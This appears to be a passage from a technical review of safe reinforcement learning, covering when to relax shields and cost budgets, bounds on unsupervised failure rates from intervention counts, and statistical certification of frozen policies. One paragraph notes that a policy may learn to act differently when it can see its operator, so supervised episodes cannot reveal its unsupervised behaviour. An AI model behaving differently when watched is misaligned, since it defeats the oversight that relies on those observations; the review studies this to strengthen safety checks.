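In six robot navigation tasks, the team used a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of five, one step every 200 rounds. The average cost per time step during training was 22% to 30% lower than with a standard version of the same algorithm, and the final reward was similar in most tasks. Most of this reduction probably came from the lower budgets, because a learner that spends equal time at 10, 15, 20 and 25 has an average budget of 17.5, 30% below 25. The robot results therefore support raising a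 budget gradually, but they are not evidence for adjusting it by feedback.

Both versions of Simmer still had a burst of violations at the start of training. Sootla and colleagues concede that this is inevitable for a learner with no model of its surroundings, even with a low starting budget. A budget affects only how the algorithm updates the policy after observing some costs, so it does not block the first harmful actions as a shield would.

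### Lucky windows

Vignola and colleagues point out that experimenters can only estimate an expected cost from a finite number of episodes. A performance threshold does not account for chance error in that estimate.

Suppose the team in the running example releases the shield after a window of 50 episodes without an intervention. Suppose also that the shield intervenes in exactly those episodes in which the policy would otherwise have failed. A policy that fails 3% of the time, three times the tolerance, passes one window with probability

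0.97⁵⁰ = 0.22

If the policy fails the first window, the team will try again. Over 20 separate windows with the same policy, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.22)²⁰ = 0.99

The rule is therefore almost certain to release this policy within 1,000 episodes. With separate windows, it does so after about 230 episodes on average. If the team checks after every episode whether the last 50 were clean, the average wait falls to about 120, because a clean run can then start at any episode. The rule also holds back acceptable policies. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes has a 40% chance of failing any given window.

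A longer window helps but does not solve the problem. With a 150-episode window, the policy that fails 3% of episodes has only a 1% chance of passing a single window, but a 19% chance of passing at least one of 20.

The fast and slow learners improve as they train, but luck can still release them early. If the team applies the 50-episode rule in separate windows from the start of training, the typical results are:

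| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Episode at which the policy meets the 1% tolerance | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Median episode of release | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| Unsupervised failure rate at release | 4% | 6% |
| Expected failures from release until the policy meets the tolerance | 30 | 210 |

The threshold adapts to the learner, since the slow one keeps its shield about three times as long. But both lose the shield much too early, and the slow learner is less safe at that point than the faster one. Its failure rate falls so gradually that it goes through four times as many windows at each level of risk, and each window is another chance of a clean run. Statistical tests that account for repeated checks can limit this error, but they need more episodes.

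### Choosing what to measure

A reward threshold can loosen the constraint on a dangerous policy even if reward is measured exactly. Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded learner in the lava grid could have passed such a threshold.

Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that a curriculum based on reward can lead the learner towards danger. In their maze, the learner starts in the bottom left corner, has to reach goals along the top and incurs a cost on hazardous ground. An existing method begins with nearby goals and moves them towards the final ones as long as the learner earns enough reward. Because the method ignores cost, it soon places many goals on the hazardous ground. The learner can then either enter the hazards to collect the reward or stay away and fail the task.

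Koprulu and colleagues' own method has one threshold for cost and another for reward. It first favours tasks in which the learner incurs little cost. Once the learner is safe in all the current tasks, the method prioritises tasks with high reward. After the learner passes the reward threshold too, the method moves the tasks towards the final ones, subject to both thresholds. In their experiments, it produced the least excess cost during training of all the curricula compared, including earlier methods with simple safety additions, and achieved optimal final performance.

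CISR also measures both reward and rescues, but its optimiser sets both thresholds to maximise final reward. The limit on rescues therefore reflects what helps the learner, which may differ from how much harm people would accept. *SB-TRPO* (2025) raises a similar objection to any positive cost budget. The number of violations a learner needs to make progress varies greatly between tasks, so engineers adjust the budget to make training work, although it is supposed to define acceptable risk. The paper therefore requires zero cost. A team that needs a positive tolerance can fix it before training and tune only the other settings, such as the length of the window.

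*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) instead starts with a loose budget and tightens it as performance improves. An attempt that exceeds the budget earns no reward. Before each update, the program runs the policy several times and searches for the smallest budget, no lower than the final budget, at which the average reward still reaches a threshold. One use of the method was to train a language model to answer maths questions with less written reasoning.

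The rule of Tzannetos and colleagues also loosens the budget if the policy gets worse, so that enough attempts still earn a reward. This is sensible for a limit on answer length, but if the budget limited harm, a worsening policy would be allowed to cause more of it.

### Lag and separate thresholds for tightening

A longer window reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it also makes the score out of date because it includes results from older versions of the policy. While the learner is improving, this delay is on the safe side because it postpones loosening. With a window of 1,000 episodes, the fast learner's expected average failure rate reaches 1% about 540 episodes after its current rate does. The delay becomes dangerous if an update damages the policy. Suppose the failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% after release. The expected average takes 111 episodes to reach 1%, and by then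 the robot will have failed five or six times.

Sootla and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied the smoothing in their controllers. With heavy smoothing, the PI controller did not respond to isolated violations, and the learner kept committing them. The Q-learning version switched too often between two neighbouring budgets when it had no smoothing. *HASARD* (2025), a set of test tasks for learners that take images as input, shows similar swings in algorithms that adjust a penalty weight. The standard adjustment made the cost fluctuate around its limit, while a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the error is changing, met the limit consistently.

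A gap between the score that loosens a constraint and the score that tightens it reduces needless switching, as in OpenAI's thresholds of 20 and 10. Suppose a team reviews a robot every 100 episodes, and the robot's true failure rate is 1%. If one failure or fewer loosens the constraint and two or more tighten it, the team will tighten after 26% of reviews. If tightening requires at least four failures, that falls to 2%. But the wider gap also makes the team slower to respond when the policy gets worse. If the failure rate rises to 3%, each review has an 81% chance of leading to tightening under the first rule and only a 35% chance under the second. A team that cares mainly about safety should make tightening easy and loosening hard, because tightening by mistake wastes time but failing to tighten can cause harm.

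A separate measurement can also trigger the tightening. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield permits an action only if its predicted cost is no higher than

τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, ρ − 1)

Here τ₀ is the normal limit, ρ is a ratio that the program monitors during operation, and λ sets the strength of the response. If τ₀ is 0.10, λ is 0.05 and ρ rises to 1.6, the limit falls to 0.07. It returns to 0.10 when ρ drops to 1 or below, and a good score cannot loosen the shield beyond that. The protection depends on how well the program predicts the cost of each action.

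Some methods relax constraints without an explicit threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding a learner early in training and lifting the shield gradually as the policy becomes safe. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars changing lanes, using a teacher policy trained in a different highway environment. The teacher intervenes when the learner's behaviour is unsafe, and does so less as the learner improves. Relaxing the constraint too early is less dangerous while the teacher can still intervene. But even a teacher that rarely intervenes is protecting the learner, so the team must still decide whether the car can drive without it.

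## Estimating unsupervised risk while the constraint is still in force

When a shield works well, good and bad policies both show few or no failures. A team could tell them apart by running test episodes without the shield, but every failure would then do real harm. Before relaxing the constraint, the team can avoid this harm by calculating an upper bound on the unsupervised failure rate from the share of episodes in which the shield intervenes.

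### Clean records that did not last

In the slippery-grid experiment of Turchetta and colleagues, five groups of learners trained under different interventions without a single failure. When they later acted without interventions, their success rates ranged from 0% to 96%, a difference that could not have been predicted from their identical safety records. The learners that never succeeded had been sent back to the start after every rescue during training, so they did not explore far enough to find the goal. These figures are not failure rates, because a learner can miss the goal without falling into the lake.

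Cao and Borrelli (2026) explain in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that a shield guarantees the safety of the action the machine executes, but not the safety of the policy behind the shield. This is also why Carr and colleagues' learners often broke the rules after the shield was suddenly switched off.

### The first intervention

Suppose the team in the running example could run the same episode twice, once with the shield on and once with it off, keeping the robot's starting position, the policy and every chance event the same. The two runs would be identical until the shield first intervened, because the shield changes an episode only by intervening.

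Now suppose that the run without the shield ends in failure. Either the shield had already intervened in the other run by that point, or it had not, and the other run ended in the same failure. The unsupervised failure rate p therefore satisfies

p ≤ i + f

Here i is the chance that a supervised episode contains at least one intervention, and f is the chance that a supervised episode fails before any intervention. The team can estimate both with the shield on.

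Wagener and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, in which f also includes failures that happen after an intervention. Their proof uses the fact that a shield never makes a permitted action less likely, so any path to failure that contains no blocked action is at least as likely with the shield on as with it off.

Suppose the team freezes the policy and watches 2,000 supervised episodes. The shield intervenes in 14 of them, and in two others the robot causes damage before any intervention. The estimates are 0.7% for i and 0.1% for f, so their sum, the estimated limit on p, is 0.8%. This is below the 1% tolerance, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the sum is about 1.2%, so the team cannot yet certify the policy.

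An episode with five interventions counts only once, because the first one puts the robot in a situation it might never have reached alone. Later interventions are therefore little evidence of what would have happened without the shield.

### A limit on rescues

Turchetta and colleagues' condition for a safe final policy is a similar bound. Let τ be the limit on expected rescues per episode, κ′ the limit on expected failures under supervision and κ the overall tolerance. By their Proposition 1, a policy within both limits also meets the tolerance without the teacher if

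τ + κ′ ≤ κ

The proof separates episodes in which the learner enters a trigger state from those in which it does not. The teacher has no effect before the first trigger state, so the chance of reaching one is the same with or without the teacher. That chance is at most τ, because the share of episodes with at least one rescue cannot exceed the average number of rescues per episode. A failure ends the episode, so episodes that reach a trigger state add at most τ to the unsupervised failure rate. The teacher never acts in the other episodes, and their failures add at most κ′.

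Limiting the average number of rescues is stricter than limiting the share of episodes that contain one. If 0.5% of episodes contain four rescues each and the rest contain none, the average is 0.02 per episode, which is twice a tolerance of 1%. When no failures get through, the first-intervention bound for the same episodes is 0.5%, which is within that tolerance.

The proposition applies only to policies that stay within the limits, and the limits may be loose. Two of the interventions on the slippery grid allowed 0.1 rescues per episode, so the proposition could not guarantee an unsupervised failure rate below 10%.

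Rescue counts might have exposed the weak policies in Lunar Lander. Learners that trained only with the narrow funnel crashed in about 23% of landings when tested without it. If training and test conditions had been the same, the bound would imply that the teacher was rescuing these learners in at least about 23% of episodes by the end of training. The published results list training failures but not rescues.

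### SAILR: making interventions costly

Wagener and colleagues' algorithm, SAILR, gives the learner a reason to avoid interventions. It needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting position, such as braking to a halt. For each action a that the learner proposes in state s, the program estimates

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup)

Q(s, a) is the risk of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Q(s, backup) is the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The program intervenes when the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η. Suppose braking now carries a 2% risk and accelerating first carries a 5% risk. The difference is 0.03, so the program blocks the acceleration when η is 0.02 but not when it is 0.04. In a state where the backup would fail anyway, the difference is small and the robot can keep exploring.

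After an intervention, the backup policy takes control, and the training data record the learner's proposed action, a penalty and the end of the episode. A blocked action therefore counts as a failure in training, whereas an ordinary filter can make the same proposal look successful. Any standard learning algorithm can train on these data.

In the simplest case, the program's risk estimates are accurate or too pessimistic, η is zero and the penalty is 1. Wagener and colleagues prove that the learned policy, running without interventions, then satisfies

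failure rate ≤ failure rate of the backup policy + ε

Both rates give less weight to failures later in an episode. The optimisation error ε is the gap between the policy's total reward and the best possible total in the task with penalties. A learner can always avoid a penalty without losing reward by choosing a permitted action. A policy within ε of the best total therefore triggers an intervention with probability at most ε. The first-intervention bound adds this probability to the failure rate under supervision, which is no higher than the backup policy's.

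It is hard to get a useful number from this guarantee. The theory assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.99, so discounted totals can reach 100. To keep ε below 0.01, the policy's total has to be within 0.01 of the best possible total, or one ten-thousandth of the range, and nobody knows the best possible total for a realistic task. A positive threshold also adds η/(1 − γ) to the bound. One version of SAILR used η = 0.08, which adds 8 to a bound on a probability. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is then meaningless. A team would learn more by counting the trained policy's interventions.

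The experiments were more encouraging than these figures. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three methods that enforce a cost budget, in two simulated tasks:

- A point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Each method trained for 500 epochs with ten random seeds.
- A half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, earned reward for speed while keeping one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground. Each method trained for 1,250 epochs with eight seeds.

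On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR beat the other methods on reward, safety after training and violations during training. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the other methods and, without interventions, earned a reward similar to Constrained Policy Optimization's.

In one half-cheetah version, the shield predicted the height of the body part one step ahead and intervened if the prediction fell outside 0.4 to 0.9. This shield allowed no violations during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Versions whose shield planned 16 steps ahead produced consistently safe policies.

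Wagener and colleagues think the one-step shield often intervened too late. If the robot is already falling, every action may lead to an intervention, leaving the learner without the permitted alternative that the proof requires. The learner can then gain by running fast and collecting the reward, even though it is penalized when it falls. In their smallest example, a path earns a reward of 1 and then leads to an unavoidable intervention. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, the path is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, slightly more than a safe path worth 0.

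The simple bound p ≤ i + f does not need a permitted alternative, so it would still have flagged these policies. They had no violations under supervision, so f was zero. If they failed often without the shield, the shield must have intervened at least that often at the end of training.

### Conditions for the bound

The estimate requires that the shield cover every dangerous state or that the team notice the failures that get past it. With full coverage, f is zero and p ≤ i. If there are gaps, the team discovers them through accidents, which it adds to f. The estimate omits harm that nobody notices, such as slow damage to a joint.

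Coverage also depends on the shield's model. In one test, Wagener and colleagues gave SAILR a model of the point robot with half its true mass. When the model assigned a cost only to actual violations, violations accumulated during training and the learned policies became less safe. When the cost instead rose as the robot approached the boundary, there were far fewer violations.

The team also has to log every override. For a filter that adjusts steering or speed, this includes small corrections, because even a slight one makes the supervised run differ from the unsupervised one.

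Estimating unsupervised risk from supervised episodes requires the policy to behave the same way when nobody is supervising it. If a robot's camera can see the operator, the policy may learn to act differently when the operator is in view, and supervised episodes cannot show what it does when the operator is gone. The team can hide the operator and remove any input that shows whether the shield is on, but it cannot prove from intervention counts that it has found every clue.

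Finally, the supervised episodes must resemble the later ones in starting position, length and amount of random exploration. In Lunar Lander, episodes timed out after 500 steps in training and 2,000 in the final test. A trained learner usually landed within 250 steps, but one that hovered had up to four times as long to crash in the test as in training.

### Silent masks

A pre-shield removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses, which prevents the team from seeing what the policy would have done. Suppose a policy gives a 30% probability to driving off a ledge and 70% to turning away. The shield removes the first option and raises the second to 100%, so the robot turns away every time and the log records no interventions.

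If the program stores the policy's original probabilities, the team can recover the missing information. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the total probability that the policy gave to blocked actions at each step, before the mask. Then

i = average over masked episodes of 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − m_T)

where T is the number of steps. A policy that gives just 1% to blocked actions at each of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one intervention. For a policy trained behind a mask, i may stay high, because many algorithms adjust only the probabilities of permitted actions and leave the blocked ones to chance.

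A post-shield hides the same information if the program records only the action the robot executed. The log then shows that the robot braked, but not that the policy's proposed action was to accelerate. The team needs both actions to use the bound.

### False alarms

The bound treats every intervention as a failure that the shield prevented. Many interventions are false alarms, in which the robot would have been fine. If h is the share of intervened episodes that would have ended in failure without the shield, then

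p = h × i + f

If a shield intervenes in 20% of episodes and one in 20 interventions prevents a real emergency, the policy's unsupervised failure rate may be 1%, but the upper bound is still 20%. The team cannot measure h from supervised episodes because the shield prevents the outcome they would need to observe. Disengagement counts for autonomous vehicles have the same problem.

In the running example, a constant share of false alarms delays release but does not prevent it. The table assumes that no failures get past the shield, that the team knows i exactly, and that it releases the shield when i falls to 1%.

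| Share of interventions that prevent a failure | Release, fast learner | Release, slow learner | Unsupervised failure rate at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | episode 3,000 | episode 12,000 | 1% |
| 50% | episode 3,700 | episode 14,800 | 0.5% |
| 10% | episode 5,300 | episode 21,200 | 0.1% |
| 5% | episode 6,000 | episode 24,000 | 0.05% |

These delays are modest because the failure rate falls exponentially and interventions fall with it. In other tasks, interventions may never become rare. For example, if Könighofer and colleagues' drone kept proposing the route between the buildings, it would keep triggering the zero-risk shield no matter how well it flew.

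SAILR's penalty pushes such a learner away from the route, but the learner loses some reward. Wagener and colleagues prove that this loss, compared with any other policy, is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the chance that the other policy would trigger the shield, plus ε. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance, the loss is at most 2 units of reward plus ε, on a scale of 100.

How useful the bound is therefore depends on why the team wants to loosen the constraint. It suits a team that wants to stop supervising the policy, because a policy that rarely triggers the shield can do without it. It is much less helpful to a team that thinks its shield is too strict, because a policy can pass only by learning to stay within the limits the team wants to loosen.

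### Reweighting old episodes

Importance weighting is another way to estimate a policy's failure rate without running it. It reuses episodes from an older policy and gives more weight to those that the new policy would produce more often. The weight of an episode is the product, over all its steps, of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability of the action under the old policy)

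The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the total number of episodes. The method doesn't require a model of the environment, because the chances of moving from one state to another are the same for both policies and cancel out.

Suppose a robot chooses once per episode between a shortcut and a safe route. The old policy takes the shortcut 10% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, it takes the shortcut 100 times and fails on five of those, and it never fails on the safe route. The new policy takes the shortcut 40% of the time, so each shortcut episode has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The new policy's estimated failure rate is 5 × 4/1,000, or 2%, which is correct if the shortcut fails 5% of the time.

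Now suppose a shield blocks the shortcut. None of the 1,000 episodes includes the shortcut, so none includes a failure, and the estimated risk of the new policy is zero. Reweighting cannot correct this estimate, because the episodes contain no data on what happens after the shortcut is taken. The program also reports no error, because it never has to divide by the shortcut's zero probability.

A team can detect the missing data from the weights, which average about 1 in a complete data set. Here each episode on the safe route has a weight of 0.6, because the new policy would take that route 60% of the time and the shield forced the old one to take it every time. The missing 0.4 is the chance that the new policy would try the shortcut and trigger the shield. A cautious team can add that 40% to the estimate, which brings it back to the first-intervention bound. Reweighting can thus estimate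 a new policy's intervention rate from old episodes, but not how many of those interventions would be false alarms.

When episodes are long, a few of them can also determine the whole estimate. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003. Turning the shield off some of the time would provide the missing data, but only by letting the robot take the dangerous actions.

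### The case for keeping the filter

A team that never removes its filter has much less need for these estimates. Oh and colleagues support this choice by proving that a perfect permanent filter does not reduce final performance. Their proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The best total reward with the filter equals the best safe policy's, because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe. So if a policy comes within a given distance of the best total reward in the filtered task, the policy and filter together are equally close to the best safe policy's total. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, they found no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

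The theorem rests on assumptions that exclude many of the cases in which people want to loosen a constraint:

- The filter is perfect. A crude filter also blocks useful actions.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the system can stay safe forever. Some tasks have no such state.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. A human supervisor who gets tired is not a fixed filter.
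- The same filter stays on after training. This rules out laboratory equipment and temporary supervisors.

The result also concerns only the performance that a learner eventually reaches, not how quickly it gets there.

Turchetta and colleagues assume the opposite, that the teacher's interventions are unavailable after training. But they add that a safety controller practical enough to use beyond training would probably become part of the agent. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how often engineers will have a good permanent filter, and less about what to do with one.

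Cao and Borrelli see a poor policy as a problem even when the filter can stay, because the filter may intervene often or make large corrections, and the machine may end up far from its intended course. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, which made the machine oscillate.

Cao and Borrelli use the filter in training to produce a network that can run without it. Their method alternates between updates that make the network imitate example actions and updates that move its actions towards the nearest ones the filter would permit. In simulated car racing, 15% of episodes had a violation with plain imitation and 1% did with their method, at the same lap time. The best version of a method that penalises violations had about six times as many as theirs. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the racing task does not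 meet the conditions of their mathematical analysis, and they attribute the improvement to the data their method collected during training. The 1% is a test result and is not guaranteed, so a team that removed the filter would still have to check the finished network against the team's tolerance for violations.

The unsupervised failure rate matters even to a team that plans to keep its filter forever, because filters can break. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy behind a filter, and it collided in 98% of episodes without the filter. If the filter for such a policy were down in one episode in 1,000, the outages would cause about one collision per 1,000 episodes. They would cause one per 100,000 if the policy failed 1% of the time on its own.

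## Certifying a frozen policy before release

A low intervention count can still be a matter of luck. A certificate allows for this through a single test, with rules that the team fixes in advance:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Choose the tolerance ε, the permitted chance of error α and the number of test episodes n.
3. Run n fresh episodes under the conditions that the policy will meet after release.
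4. Count the failures and calculate the upper confidence bound U.
5. If U is at most ε, release the constraint for this policy. Otherwise keep the constraint in force.

Freezing a policy includes fixing how it picks actions. The same policy can have a different failure rate when it always takes its most probable action than when it samples from its action probabilities. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) therefore reports separate test results for the two methods.

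Training episodes cannot serve as test episodes because they come from older versions of the policy and the algorithm has already used them to adjust it. The test episodes must also be independent of one another. A simulator can draw a new starting position and new random disturbances for each episode. If a physical robot runs 299 episodes in one afternoon, they all share the same light and floor, so they provide less evidence than the formulas below assume.

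### How many clean episodes

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants to avoid releasing any policy with p above ε. Among those policies, one just above ε is the most likely to pass, with a probability of almost (1 − ε)ⁿ. The test is strict enough if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean episodes:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε)

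For a tolerance of 1% and an error chance of 5%, this is −2.996/−0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 clean episodes.

| Tolerance | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | Clean episodes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, but each tenfold cut in the tolerance makes it ten times as long. If an episode takes five minutes, a test at 95% confidence takes 25 hours for a tolerance of 1%, 10 days for 0.1% and 104 days for 0.01%.

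The same formula gives the bound after any number of clean episodes:

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, U is 26% after ten clean episodes and 0.3% after 1,000.

### When some episodes fail

A test can also allow for failures. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Suppose k of the n episodes fail. The upper bound U is the failure rate at which a result this good or better has a probability of exactly α:

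sum over j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × Uʲ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. If the true failure rate were higher than U, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be less than α. When k = 0, the sum has only one term and reduces to the formula for clean episodes.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to test policies whose inner workings are hidden from the tester. It calculates the bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which avoids solving the equation by trial and error. The paper rejects the common normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured failure rate. When no episode fails, the measured rate and its standard error are both zero, so the approximation would certify a policy as perfect after a single clean episode.

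### The price of certification

At episode 4,000 of the running example, when the fixed schedule has removed the shield, the fast learner fails 0.37% of the time and the slow learner 7.4%. If the team freezes the policy at that point and runs the 299-episode test, the slow learner has less than one chance in a billion of passing. The test therefore catches the mistake that the schedule made. But the fast learner passes only about one time in three, since

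(1 − 0.0037)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.33

Two times in three, a policy that is safe enough stays behind its shield. The team can improve those odds by running a longer test that permits some failures. Each test in this table keeps the error chance at 5% for a tolerance of 1%:

| Failures permitted | Test episodes | Chance that a policy failing 0.37% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 33% |
| 1 | 473 | 48% |
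| 2 | 628 | 60% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 81% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 95% |

The team has to pick a row before the test starts. If the team begins with the shortest test and switches to a longer one after a failure, the policy gets an extra chance to pass, and the probability of error can rise above 5%.

Another option is to keep the 299-episode test and train for longer. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy must fail in no more than 0.017% of episodes, about a fifty-eighth of the tolerance. The fast learner would reach that rate after 7,100 training episodes and the slow one after 28,200. With the 1,693-episode test, they would have the same chance of passing after 4,000 and 16,000 training episodes. The longer test would therefore reduce the total number of training and test episodes from 7,400 to 5,700 for the fast learner and from 28,500 to 17,700 for the slow one, although the policy learns nothing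 during testing.

The number of test episodes needed rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the tolerance. For a tolerance of 5% at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough if none fails. If 100 fail, the test needs 2,275 episodes, a measured failure rate of 4.4%. They tested twelve policies in simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each, and counted an episode as failed if the robot did not complete the task or exceeded a safety budget. Only two policies passed. Among those that did not, one that drove a small car failed in 4.6% of episodes, but even 10,000 episodes could not certify it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. Part of the gap between those two figures came from an adjustment for testing each policy under nine sets of conditions.

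A failed test doesn't show that a policy is dangerous. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* describes such a result as inconclusive and distinguishes the claim that the measured rate is within the limit from the claim that its upper bound is. Only the second claim supports a certificate.

The 5% error chance is the chance that the bound falls below the true failure rate, not the chance of a wrongful release. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that many wrong bounds are harmless. If a policy fails 0.5% of the time and the bound is 0.4%, the bound is wrong, but the policy is still within a 1% tolerance. Wrongful releases are therefore no more common than wrong bounds.

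However, when most candidates are unsafe, the share of released policies that are unsafe can be far higher than the 5% error chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies with the 299-episode test and releases those that pass. Of these policies, 900 fail in 1.2% of episodes and 100 fail in 0.37%. About 24 of the 900 pass, which is less than 3%, along with about 33 of the 100. More than 40% of the released policies are then over the tolerance, though only slightly.

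### Testing the policy without its shield

A certificate applies only to the system tested. If the team tested the slow learner at episode 4,000 with a sound shield on and counted only actual damage, the robot would pass. That certificate would be correct for the robot with its shield but would not cover the policy without it.

The test should match what will run after release. If the shield will stay on, the team should certify the policy and shield together. If the team plans to loosen the shield's risk threshold from 3% to 5%, it should certify the policy with the 5% shield. If the shield will be removed, the team has to certify the policy alone. It can still run that test with the shield on if it counts every intervention as a failure.

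False alarms make such a test harder to pass. If half of the fast learner's interventions are false alarms, its chance of passing the 299-episode test falls from 33% to 11%. Testing without the shield avoids this problem but risks real harm. The 299-episode test limits that harm to one failure, because the team can stop as soon as the policy fails. In the test that permits ten failures, there could be eleven before the team stops.

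### Separate data for choosing and testing

Sometimes running a new policy is too dangerous or expensive even for a test. Testers then have to judge it from data that another policy collected, as Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a method for this case. The user sets a minimum performance, often that of the policy already in use, and an error chance δ, which plays the role of α. The method then takes these steps:

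1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate policy that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
3. Use importance weighting on the test episodes to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

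The split keeps the search from choosing a policy because it happened to do well on the test data. If the method tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its error chance could be as high as 2δ, and the bound grows with the number of candidates. For example, if ten policies all fail just over 1% of the time and each gets its own 299-episode test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. With a separate test set, the method can search through thousands of policies because it tests only the one it selects. The δ bound covers one round of searching and testing. Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* that over k rounds the chance of at least one error can reach kδ.

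Being able to return no solution is just as important. A method that must always produce a new policy will produce a bad one when the data are poor. If the method returns no solution instead, the old policy stays in use, just as the shield stays on after a failed test.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid task, on advertising data from a large company and on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. Their most cautious version, which makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, needed 900 recorded episodes to improve the Mountain Car policy. A refinement that prevents the search from fitting the training data too closely reduced this to 400, and versions with approximate bounds needed as few as 50. The method never approved a bad policy in the grid or advertising tasks, and it did so in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car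 trials, when up to 5% was permitted. The low error rate suggests that the method also rejected many policies that were good enough.

Reweighting leaves out actions that the old policy never took, as in the example of the blocked shortcut, so its estimates can be too low. Underestimating performance is safe because it makes the candidate harder to approve, but underestimating the failure rate can lead to a wrongful release. A team should therefore estimate the rate of clean episodes instead.

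*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a driving program. A new policy replaces the current one only if the lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The program also keeps a hand-written driving policy and uses the learned policy only when it outperforms the hand-written one. The paper reports driving efficiency 19.2% higher than with an ordinary learning algorithm and 30.7% higher than with the hand-written policy alone. Since the hand-written policy remains available, these results don't show how the learned policy would perform without it.

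### Seldonian algorithms and insulin doses

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it meets conditions of the form

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures unwanted behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable. For a release decision, g could be the unsupervised failure rate minus the tolerance. The condition requires that, across all the data sets it might receive, the algorithm return an unacceptable solution at most a fraction δ of the time.

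The algorithm's designer must ensure that this condition holds. The user supplies only δ and a way of recognising unwanted behaviour, and does not have to work out how large a penalty would prevent it.

The researchers demonstrated this with insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy determines how much insulin a person injects before a meal, and each episode is one day. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm looked for a better dosing policy that would not increase hypoglycaemia compared with the current one.

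A standard algorithm often returned policies that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with three to six months of data. By the formula for clean episodes, 200 trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the simulator. Also, the condition only compares a new policy with the current doses, so if those cause too much hypoglycaemia, a new policy could meet the condition and still be unsafe.

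*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes that later work has extended the approach to learning from recorded data with several goals and to environments that change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split and the same option of returning no solution to language models. Seldonian algorithms cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained, a limitation that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses.

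### Certified data and policies that abstain

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the training data rather than the policy. The learner imitates recorded episodes, so the aim is to give it mostly safe ones. A program learns to score episodes for safety from pairs of short clips, where each pair's label shows only which clip is safer. A labeller then checks 200 randomly chosen episodes and records whether each went over its cost budget.

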